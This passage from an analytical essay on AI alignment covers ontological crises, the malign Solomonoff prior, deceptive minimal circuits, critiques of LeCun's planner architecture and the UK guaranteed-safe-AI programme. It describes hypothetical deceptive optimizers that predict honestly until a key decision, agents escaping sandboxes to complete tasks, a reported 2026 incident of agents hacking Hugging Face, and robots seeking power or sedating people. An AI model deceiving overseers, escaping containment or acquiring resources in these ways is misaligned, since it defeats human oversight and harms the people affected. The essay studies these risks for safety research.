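*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of states the world can be in according to the agent's model. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not be included at all. It can't score any plan until something translates its goal into the new model's terms.

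Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal on the agent's sensor readings, which remain available when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world itself, and because an agent may manipulate its readings, as with the delusion box. Programmers could also forbid the agent to change its model, but that would leave it much less capable.

De Blanc's method translates the goal U, which scores the old states, into one that scores the new states. A map φ assigns each new state to one old state, or to several with a probability for each. The agent then scores a new state s by the average value of U(φ(s)).

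A good map lets either model stand in for the other. To check this, de Blanc starts from a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back with a second map. The translated result should match the new model's prediction. He makes the same check in the other direction, compares the sensor readings that the two models predict, and adds up the mismatches. A simple search adjusts both maps to make the total small.

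In de Blanc's test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs sends each end to the matching end, new cell 2 to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. It splits the middle cell about evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The translated goal gives 1 for the right end and 0 for every other cell, as he thinks most people would expect. He allows that one could, at a stretch, argue that the goal should be the cell just before the end, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

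The same map gives a more troubling result for a different goal. Suppose a programmer wants a robot to stand at a charger two steps from the left wall, and writes "cell 3" as the goal. In a corridor of four cells, cell 3 is also one step from the right wall. In a corridor of five, the two descriptions refer to different cells.

| Translation of "cell 3" | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
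|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps from the left wall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One step from the right wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| De Blanc's map | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's map, the robot goes to cell 4 and never charges. The map matches states by what the agent can do and see there, and neither model contains the charger. If the charger were next to the right wall, the same map would give the correct answer. Choosing between the translations requires knowing why the programmer wrote "cell 3".

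De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models with unchanged sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models.

The corridor resembles the red-door maze. In both, two descriptions of the goal pick out the same thing in every case that people considered, but later pick out different things. In goal misgeneralization, training produces one of the possible goals, but nobody knows which one. In the corridor, the goal's code stays the same while what it picks out changes. The robot's forecast can be perfectly accurate when judged by its translated goal, so the failure is a specification error. Replacing a model with a better one can therefore reduce the model error but increase the specification error.

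An engineered system has an advantage here. The change happens at a known moment, when the system adopts the new model, and people can inspect the map or make the system stop and ask. De Blanc suggests translating the goal into every candidate model before turning the agent on. This requires knowing the candidates in advance, and people can check the translations only if they understand the models. They usually understand models they designed, but may not understand those the agent learned.

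### Predicting with every possible program

Some systems weigh many models at once instead of replacing one with another. Solomonoff induction is the theoretical extreme, because it considers every possible program. Each program that reproduces the data so far votes on what comes next, and its vote halves with every additional bit of length. The probability of a string x is:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p that output x

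Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit them. A 10-bit program continues with 0 and a 12-bit program continues with 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the predicted probability of 0 is 80%.

The Solomonoff prior is the set of weights that programs have before any data arrive. The weights depend on the programming language, because a program may be short in one language and long in another. They don't depend on running time, so a short program that takes billions of years to run still gets a large weight. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, but researchers use it as an ideal of prediction from data.

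People wrote the whole rule, and it involves no neural network, but it relies on votes from programs that nobody wrote, some of which could contain agents.

### The malign-prior argument

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such agents could take control of important predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument more plainly, in roughly six steps.

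1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent life evolves. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes only a few bytes in a suitable language. Adding a starting pattern and a rule for reading out results, Xu arrives at about 16 bytes, and suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.
2. Some inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They infer that events in their universe affect the predictions of anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior.
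3. Some of them care about what happens in other universes. They look for places where somebody is using the prior to make an important decision, and work out what data that person has seen.
4. They reproduce those data in a part of their universe that a short program would be likely to read out. The program that contains them then predicts correctly and keeps its vote.
5. This program is short enough to compete with programs that predict the same data honestly.
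6. When the important decision comes, the inhabitants change the output to suit themselves.

Most of the dispute is about step 5, because a difference of a few bits in length greatly changes a program's weight in the prediction. Suppose the best honest program is 1,000 bits long. A rival of 995 bits has 32 times its weight, or 97% of their combined weight. A rival of 1,010 bits has only 0.1%.

A program could predict the data by simulating our universe directly, but it would also have to specify which camera or keyboard in that universe produced the data, which is probably complicated. The inhabitants of the other universe can work this out for themselves, so their program doesn't have to contain it. They can also concentrate on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion versions of the prior, those in which their own universe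 has a short description, and about one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on these cases would give their program an advantage of roughly 30 to 40 bits.

The dishonesty adds nothing to the program's length, because the plan to predict well and then deceive comes from the program's inhabitants and doesn't have to be written into the code. This is close to deceptive alignment, but it arises among hypotheses competing for votes rather than in a network being trained.

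### Would such hypotheses carry enough weight?

The inhabitants can't see which part of their universe the program reads out. Xu replies that they could send the same message through many likely places at once. Agents from different universes might also want opposite things and cancel out each other's influence. But votes fall so steeply with program length that agents in one simple universe could outweigh those in all the others who care about a given decision.

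Another doubt is whether this counts as an attack. If a sound method of prediction gives real weight to the hypothesis that it is in a simulation, perhaps its users should too. Wyeth once held this view, but now thinks, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), that Solomonoff induction makes a real mistake: it doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under the prior, its data could have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a program that models our world directly needs extra bits to explain why the data come from a robot's sensors. Simulators would only have reason to imitate decision-makers, so their program can leave out most of those bits.

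In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy says she thinks the problem would threaten any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions. If so, replacing Solomonoff induction with something more practical wouldn't remove the problem.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the other universe would have to meet so many conditions. It must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may take many bits. That life must care a great deal about other universes and have enormous computing power to spare. The hypothesis also loses weight, though perhaps slowly, whenever an important moment passes without interference.

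*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, focuses mainly on computing power. The simulated inhabitants can influence the Solomonoff prior, but they live inside a computable program, so they can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. This means they can't work out what those users will do. They can only study people who use a practical approximation, and they have little influence on such methods. A practical method would favor fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it predicts anything is extremely slow.

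Self-simulation makes this worse. If the inhabitants simulate a predictor that runs their own program, the simulated copy of them lags behind, so they have already produced an output by the time they see the predictor read it.

One reply compares the inhabitants to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials will judge the advice and exploit that, without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist answers that rough knowledge may not be enough, because small errors can have large effects in a system that refers to itself. This objection seems strong against the usual version of the argument, but it doesn't show that a program search with a lot of computing power is safe. Neither side has established how much the inhabitants would need to know.

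A commenter on Wyeth's essay prefers a version that a computer could run in principle, which considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its total loss over all predictions is guaranteed to exceed that of any program in the set by at most about that program's length in bits. This guarantee still allows a few very large errors. If the best program is 100 bits long and always right, the predictor could give the truth a probability of only 1 in 1,000 on ten occasions, since each adds about 10 bits of loss. Random errors of this kind might do little harm, but another commenter objected that a hypothesis with goals can wait until a false prediction helps it most.

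### The smallest circuit for a task

If too much computing is the problem, a designer could search for the smallest or fastest solution instead of the shortest description. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a task can contain a "daemon", his word for an agent that performs well only because this serves its own goals. (A circuit is a network of logic gates. The smallest one corresponds roughly to the fastest program.)

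He suspects that it can't. A daemon has to reason about whether to predict well, and a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict well. But this is hard to prove. The obvious proof would give a procedure for converting any circuit that contains a daemon into a smaller one that does the same job, and no efficient procedure can do this if the daemon's computation is scrambled as thoroughly as an encrypted message.

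A lookup table contains no agent, but it is rarely the smallest circuit. A table for 30 yes-or-no inputs needs about a billion entries. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski (2021) points out that textbook AI algorithms exist to avoid such exhaustive computation, so we should expect the smallest circuit for a hard task to use sophisticated methods, possibly including search.

A commenter on Christiano's question proposed a counterexample. A circuit has to predict what a person will say after thinking for n steps, where n is at most 10. A straightforward circuit chains together ten copies of a one-step simulator and adds a switch that selects the result of step n. A circuit that omits the switch and always uses step 10 is smaller. It also fits the training data perfectly if the simulated person has resolved to keep the answer from step n whenever the question might come from those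 data. On any other question, the person can use the extra steps to change the answer. The task already requires simulating an agent, but minimizing the circuit gives that agent the extra steps.

Hubinger's argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) doesn't need a simulated person. The smallest circuit that can handle many different tasks may search for a suitable model for each task as it comes up. The fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest model, so it could find an unsafe model even if the fastest one would be safe. Marc Carauleanu writes in a later post on speed and deception that the safety a preference for speed was supposed to provide doesn't carry over to models found this way. Demski mentions a second counterexample, by Kosoy, but considers the question open because different definitions could lead to a different answer.

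### Inner misalignment or the wrong specification?

Demski thinks the central problem is that nobody can rule out a misaligned optimizer. A rich set of programs contains misaligned optimizers, a powerful search keeps only the programs with the best scores, and some of those optimizers will score very well. He wrote his essay because he thought researchers were wrong to focus on finding flaws in particular stories about how a misaligned optimizer might arise.

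John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented on the essay that many of these cases aren't inner-alignment failures. In his example, Dr Nefarious wants to manipulate people through their predictions of him, and someone asks a model what he will do. The answer is useless as a prediction unless it depends on what he will really do, but if it does, he can use it to influence the person who asked. Wentworth says this is an outer-alignment problem, even though it looks like a hostile agent inside the model, because people don't know what they want the model to do in this situation.

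He argues more generally that an objective means nothing without the data and the prior. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in a classifier's training data has the same effect as swapping them in its objective. If one swap is a mistake in specifying what people want, so is the other. A full specification would therefore include the objective, the data and the prior, and the solution that best meets it would be good. The only inner-alignment problem left would be agents that exploit an imperfect search for that solution.

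Demski answers that a failure can belong to both categories. He also disputes that the search has a complete scoring rule. A learning algorithm usually lacks the information to score its candidates properly, because what matters is how they will do on future cases. It fills the gap with its prior and the tendencies of its search, and Demski thinks inner optimizers enter there. He wants to treat them as one problem, whichever label the prior gets, because somebody has to solve it either way. He doubts that specifying what people want, in the ordinary sense, would remove the agents from a prior. Wentworth found it plausible that researchers could separate handling uncertainty from specifying goals. Demski largely accepted that distinction, which brought their views closer together.

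Wentworth's classification has some merit for engineered systems, because people choose the prior and can read it, so a bad prior is an error in something they wrote. But reading "give shorter programs more weight" doesn't reveal an agent, just as reading H59 didn't immediately show why it succeeded. To find the agent, people would have to examine the hypotheses that the prior favors, which is the kind of work Demski has in mind.

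Suppose the delivery planner used such a predictor as its world model. It would still apply its written objective U to every forecast, so a false forecast would count as model error. An outdated map also causes model error, but this error would come from an optimizer that chose when to make it.

### Which engineered systems are exposed

Exposure depends on how freely the system can change its set of states, and on how large its hypotheses can become.

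| System | Can its goal change meaning? | Can its hypotheses contain agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a fixed model and a short list of actions | No | No |
| Planner that updates travel times on a fixed map | No | No |
| Planner that builds new sets of states from data | Yes | Only if its models can run a search |
| Search over short rules, as in Eurisko | Only if it can redefine concepts in the goal | Very unlikely |
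| Open-ended search over long programs | Yes, if the goal refers to parts of those programs | Possibly |

For the last kind of system, the subject of the data also matters. Demski argues that if the data come from a world full of people, even an honest program that only predicts has to describe agents and planning, so a dishonest program may need few extra bits to describe its goals. Programs that predict the stresses in a steel beam have much less need to describe agents than programs that predict human conversation. Evolved programs like AlphaEvolve's run for a hundred seconds, which is too short to simulate a civilization, though they could contain a simpler optimizer.

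One proposed defense has the system act only when its best hypotheses, say the top 100, agree, and otherwise ask a person. If one of them is always accurate and harmless, the others can't make the system act on a false prediction. But a hostile hypothesis can still deliberately disagree, which lets it control when the system stops to ask. Demski's example is a self-driving car that asks for guidance in the middle of an evasive maneuver.

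## Systems that combine a written objective with learned parts

Engineers might add learned parts other than a predictor to a planner with a written objective. Nobody knows how to specify by hand everything a household robot has to recognize and predict, so some designs keep a written objective and train most of the other parts. Whether such a system still ends up with a learned objective depends on which parts are trained and what the training rewards.

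### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a prominent design for an agent with six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from camera images and other sensor readings. A world model predicts how that state would change if the agent took certain actions. An actor proposes the actions, and a cost module gives each predicted state a number that the agent tries to keep low. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

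The cost module has two halves. People write the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it, because LeCun wants to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Its terms might represent pain when a joint takes too much force, hunger when the battery runs low, curiosity, or pleasure in human company. The other half, the critic, is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so that the agent doesn't have to simulate the distant future every time it plans. The memory supplies a past state s(τ) and the intrinsic cost that followed some time δ later, and training adjusts the critic TC to reduce the squared error:

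(IC(s(τ+δ)) − TC(s(τ)))²

The cost of a state is a weighted sum of the written terms and the critic's terms:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

During planning, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their costs. Because the modules are differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost. It uses this to revise the sequence until the total stops falling, then carries out the first action and plans again.

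LeCun thinks this makes such agents safe. In a February 2025 talk in Paris (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*), he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. His company, AMI Labs, says it aims to build systems that plan actions to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails. A guardrail could be a large fixed penalty on any plan that brings a robot's arm within half a meter of a person. The planner would then avoid such plans in every situation, whereas fine-tuning only makes bad behavior less likely.

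This is partly right, because a planner does apply its cost function to every plan it considers. But the half-meter rule works only if the perception module recognizes people and the world model predicts where they will be. LeCun also argues that writing an objective is much easier than programming a behavior directly, and that an agent with an objective handles surprises better because it can find a new way to reach its goal. That flexibility also lets the agent reach its goal in ways that nobody wanted.

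LeCun's explanation of recent accidents raises a similar difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, and says the agents did exactly what people had asked. If he is right that the agents were following their instructions, a planner with a written cost could escape in the same way. If its world model included the hole in the sandbox and its cost covered only the task, it would rank an escape that helps with the task above staying inside.

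### A learned classifier inside the cost

LeCun suggests giving the agent a low cost when people nearby are happy, but nobody can write a formula that recognizes happiness in camera images. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) tries to work out what an engineer would do instead. He presents the result as a guess because LeCun's paper discusses social motives in only a few phrases.

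In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether the robot is interacting with humans and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into one score and train a network to predict it. They then freeze the network's weights and install it in the intrinsic cost.

The result is immutable, as LeCun requires, but people didn't write the criterion. They chose the five questions, and training produced the function that answers them. The system therefore has a learned objective as soon as engineers install the classifier, even though its search is hand-written and its cost function never changes. The flight-booking assistant had the same problem with only three learned weights. Freezing the classifier prevents drift but preserves any mistakes from training.

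Byrnes calls this an out-of-distribution problem, meaning that the classifier has to judge scenes very unlike the ones people rated. He imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on a drip of morphine and heroin, for which they deliriously praise it. The classifier might give this scene the highest scores for company, joy and praise, and detect no pain. In a milder example, the AI finds that it likes films of happy people, starts editing its own, and discovers a texture that makes the classifier's score rise sharply.

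LeCun's planner seems particularly good at finding inputs that cause a network to make errors, because it follows the gradient of the cost through the world model. Following the gradient of a network's output is a standard way to construct such inputs, which are called adversarial examples.

Some of Byrnes's objections would apply even if people wrote every term of the cost. If an agent has a hunger term and infers that its owners might not recharge it, it has a motive to secure its own power supply. Curiosity gives it a motive to get around anyone who would keep it from new experiences. Removing these terms may not help much, because the agent might need curiosity to learn at all, and even a wish to design a better solar cell would give it a reason to acquire resources. Byrnes thinks humans with these drives are often kind because they also have social motives, which nobody knows how to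 write as code.

### When a better critic makes the agent less safe

The critic can also generalize badly, because it learned from situations the agent has been in, and the planner uses it to evaluate situations the agent has never seen. If the critic badly overrates some strange plan, a wide search is likely to find that plan. Byrnes relates the classifier's problem to outer alignment and the critic's to inner alignment. The critic's estimate takes the place of L in the earlier formula for a trained policy, so the inner alignment gap can reappear.

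This gap differs from the maze agent's because the intrinsic cost keeps correcting the critic. A critic that underestimates the cost of driving fast on ice will estimate it more accurately after a few skids. But the correction comes only after the agent has acted, so it does not prevent a plan from causing irreversible harm the first time.

Making a critic predict its reward more accurately can make the system less safe. In his morphine example, Byrnes points out that an AI whose classifier would give the scene a high score (here equivalent to a low cost) won't necessarily want to bring it about, much as he isn't trying to get heroin. The critic may not predict the high score, whereas a more accurate critic would be more likely to. A made-up case of a robot in a care home illustrates the risk.

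| Plan | Classifier's score | True value | Crude critic's prediction | Accurate critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play music | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sedate the residents | 9 | −10 | 2 | 9 |

The robot plays music when it uses the crude critic and sedates everyone when it uses the accurate one. The accurate critic removes the inner alignment gap, so the classifier's mistake now determines what the robot does. The crude critic hid that mistake, just as a weak search hid planner B's wrong goal earlier.

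So it may be a mistake to solve the two problems separately. Byrnes mentions that if people could read the trained critic, they could check directly whether it favors plans they want, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. He also sees some advantage in an architecture with a labeled world model and a labeled critic, because researchers know where each one is and how it gets updated, even if each consists of a trillion unreadable numbers. A commenter on his essay doubts that the labels would be accurate, since a critic may do some planning and an actor may learn to maximize something other than the critic's output.

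### A fixed cost on a changing world model

Another commenter pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost would take the world model's internal representation as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the classifier more reliable but would make labeling harder for people. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the representation might emphasize either fact, and the right label depends on which one it emphasizes.

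It also means that the cost stays fixed while its input changes. Suppose the cost module reads the number in position 17 of the representation as the distance to the nearest person. If further training moves that information elsewhere, the module will still treat position 17 as the distance. This is an ontological crisis like the one in the corridor, except that there would be no clear moment of replacement at which someone could inspect the translation.

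A commenter in the same discussion responds that immutability is a matter of degree. A module that engineers replace with each new version is also learning, only slowly. Engineers could slow the world model's learning too, so that the critic, the interpretability tools and people's understanding of the system could keep pace. The commenter thinks the higher levels of the world model might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time. This would probably work better than applying a fixed cost function to a changing representation, but it would remove much of the reason for using a learned world model.

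The same commenter thinks a modified form of LeCun's design might be alignable. The main addition is an "altruism controller", which tracks how much of a plan's appeal comes from social terms and how much from terms such as power or curiosity. An unusual balance would make the agent stop and reconsider the plan. This might catch a robot that neglects people to save its battery. It wouldn't catch the care-home robot, because the sedation plan scores well on the social terms, which the controller treats as a good sign. The commenter concedes that the controller could fail in unforeseen ways or that the robot could tamper with it, and claims no proof of safety.

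Recent theory partly supports the hope for stable representations. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero about LeJEPA, a method for training such world models. Under certain conditions, the method recovers the real variables behind its images, such as an object's position and speed, up to a linear rotation. For example, a model might store a position along two diagonal axes instead of as east and north. Planning with the learned variables then gives the same actions as planning with the real ones. A cost term that uses one particular number would still need a new mapping after each retraining, since the axes may rotate.

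For the model to recover the variables, they must follow a normal distribution, and the training data must explore the possibilities evenly. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, the model recovered the joint angles from evenly spread data with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from a policy pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. An agent that learns from its own work collects mostly this goal-directed data.

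The training objective matters as much as the data. Training a world model only to predict does not bias it toward low-cost outcomes. But LeCun writes that the agent can also pass gradients of the cost back through the world model and perception for learning. If engineers trained the world model to reduce predicted cost, it could do so by predicting that gravel is safe. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay on the design, warns that the world model or configurator could learn implicit policies, depending on how engineers train the system.

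The configurator is a weak point. It sets the weights u in the cost formula, so it could reduce the weight on a safety term to nearly zero without changing the term itself. If training shapes those settings, the agent pursues a learned mixture of written terms. A configurator that chooses from a short list of human-written settings would avoid this. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to construct and train the configurator among the open questions.

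### Learned proposers and hard-coded search

Planning is slow, so LeCun also gives the actor a fast mode. The agent first plans in many situations. A policy network is then trained to imitate the planner's choices, after which it can act without the world model or the cost module.

A policy trained to imitate a correct planner can still learn the wrong goal. A policy that imitates planner A's routes through mazes with red exits could learn to seek red doors, as the trained agent did, and end up in the closet. The written objective would still be in the code, but it would no longer be used to choose actions.

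LeCun describes a safer use of the same network, in which its output is only the starting point for a new search. Planner A would check the path to the closet, find no exit there and keep looking. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model similarly proposes code and a separate evaluation scores it.

A proposer can still influence the result through what it leaves out. If it offers 100 routes that all pass a red door, the planner will pick the best of those 100. Adding an ordinary hand-written route to every list guarantees that the chosen route scores at least as well as that one by the written objective. It doesn't guarantee that the chosen route is really better, because the world model may overrate some plans, and a capable proposer with its own goal could exploit that.

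Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a hard-coded search could make a learned optimizer less likely to form. Training favors a network that searches internally if searching improves its results. When the surrounding program already searches through moves, as AlphaZero's does in chess and Go, the network only has to judge positions and suggest moves, so it gains less from doing its own search.

Readers of *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* disagreed about whether the system's learned modules would become optimizers too. One asked what would create pressure for another optimizer in a system that already is one. Another answered that each module has its own job and could do it better by optimizing something. Both seem right, but about different tasks. A tree search over chess moves removes most of the need for learned parts to search over those moves themselves,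 but it doesn't help a world model predict customers, who make their own plans.

The benefit also depends on how much search engineers can afford to run. If they cut the number of simulated moves to save money, training rewards a network that makes up for the missing search internally. Byrnes considers a hidden planner inside the world model quite unlikely in this kind of system and thinks engineers could mitigate the risk. He is more worried about the visible planner following its cost and critic.

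### Guaranteed safe AI

Another approach leaves the learned parts unchanged and checks the system against a written objective. David Dalrymple and colleagues call it guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

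The AI system may be a trained network with an unknown goal. Suppose the specification for the maze agent is that it must never enter a closet. A monitor with a correct map could check every step and switch to a simple backup controller before the agent enters one. The agent would still be looking for red doors, so its inner alignment gap would remain, but it couldn't cause the one kind of harm the specification rules out. It also might never reach the exit, because a safety specification doesn't require the agent to complete its task.

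One kind of proof uses a Lyapunov function, a formula that gives every state a number, like the height of a ball in a valley. If every action the controller takes lowers the number, and every state outside the safe region has a higher number than the starting state, the system can't leave the safe region. These formulas are hard to find but much easier to check. Engineers can train a network to find one and rely on a small program to check it, so they don't have to trust the network.

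The proof covers the model, however, and the real world may differ. Suppose it bounds the chance of a violation at ε over H steps. If the model's probability for any event in a single step is off by at most δ, the real chance of a violation is at most:

ε + Hδ

With ε at one in a million, δ at 0.0001 and H at 1,000, the bound is about 10%. Nearly all of it comes from the world model, so a stricter proof would hardly lower it.

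Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend conservative models, which allow for more possibilities than are likely to occur. For the delivery robot, the model could state that each leg of a route succeeds at least 90% of the time. The proof would then guarantee at least a 53% chance of completing any six-leg route. That guarantee holds on both pavement and gravel, but it is too weak to be much use, and a patch of ice could still make it false by lowering a leg's success rate below 90%.

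The most serious difficulty with the approach is that the world model should include every future effect that bears on the specification. The model can leave out irrelevant detail, so this requirement is reasonable for a power grid controller. But for an assistant that talks to millions of people, the relevant effects include what those people go on to believe and do, and nobody has a model that usefully bounds those effects.

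The specification is no easier to write. "Never enter the closet" is simple to state, but "never harm anyone" isn't, and a proof of the wrong requirement is as misleading as the useless controller that never granted a request. Ammann (2026) acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* that as proofs scale up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit with great care. One option in that document is to bound the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This avoids blaming the system for storms and illnesses, but people still have to define harm.

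### What became of the UK programme

*Safeguarded AI* sets out plans for a £59 million British research programme that tries to put these ideas into practice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the programme since mid-2024 and plans to end it in late 2027. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

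In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains why he stopped the search for a team to develop specialized AI for the programme. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive by default. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modeling and verification.

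ARIA also dropped a planned second round of physical applications in favor of cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the work was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface. The agency had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but it says rapid progress has proved this hope wrong. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over from Dalrymple as programme director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

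After these changes, the programme is no longer mainly a test of whether guarantees can contain a powerful general AI. In the current version, trained AI agents write software together with a proof that it is correct, and a small trusted program checks the proof. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems. The changes don't refute the technical idea, since much of the reasoning behind them concerns timing and politics.

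This arrangement offers one answer to the problem of learned objectives, because the trained agent doesn't have to run the finished product. The firewall could be ordinary code with no goal of its own. Requiring a proof would also block a patch that deletes a security check, as GenProg's did, if the specification mentioned the check. Dalrymple argues more generally that proofs are much harder to game than tests.

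The security benefits have precedent. In an American military research programme about a decade ago, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. One of these components was the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. The effort of writing proofs has historically grown too fast with system size for large systems to be verified. Ammann is betting that AI agents can change this, though she notes that how much they help will depend on how aligned and reliable they are.

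### Can these systems keep up?

A safer design has limited value if developers get far better results from another one. LeCun said in a May 2025 interview that scaling up trained language models would not lead to human-level AI. He argues in the 2022 paper that learned world models could explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours while machines need vast numbers of trials.

The best evidence for his view comes from robotics. In June 2025 his group at Meta published V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. According to the paper's abstract, quoted by Language Log, the group then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings and used it to plan the movements of robot arms in two laboratories. The arms picked up and placed objects, though the model had not been trained on that task or on data from those laboratories' robots. The group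 specified the goal as an image of the desired result.

Investors have taken the idea seriously. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a $3.5 billion valuation, before it had any commercial product, according to Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*. The investment reflects confidence in LeCun more than progress. In May 2026, his group released a benchmark alongside the proof about LeJEPA. According to Tech Times, the benchmark results showed that current world models are brittle.

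Language models have advanced quickly on tasks that people can do at a computer. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. No planner with a written objective and a learned world model has shown anything comparable in open-ended work. Dalrymple's decision to wait for general models instead of funding specialized ones also suggests that such planners are behind.

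AlphaZero shows that a system with a written objective can perform well when the objective is easy to write. Its programmers could define a win in chess exactly, and its combination of search and learned judgment beat the strongest conventional programs. Robot arms that match a picture are similar, because someone can photograph the goal. But a photograph or a short formula can't capture what makes a hospital well run. For tasks like that, even with a perfect world model, engineers would still face Byrnes's problem of what to put into the cost function.

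Trained models can pursue goals that are hard to write down because they absorb a great deal of unwritten knowledge about what people want. For the same reason, nobody can inspect a trained model and tell what it has learned to pursue. Hybrid systems therefore seem most likely to compete in areas such as robotics, industrial control and verified software, where people can state the goal and check the result. Elsewhere, developers will be under pressure to let a trained network judge success, which introduces the learned objective that the design was supposed to avoid.
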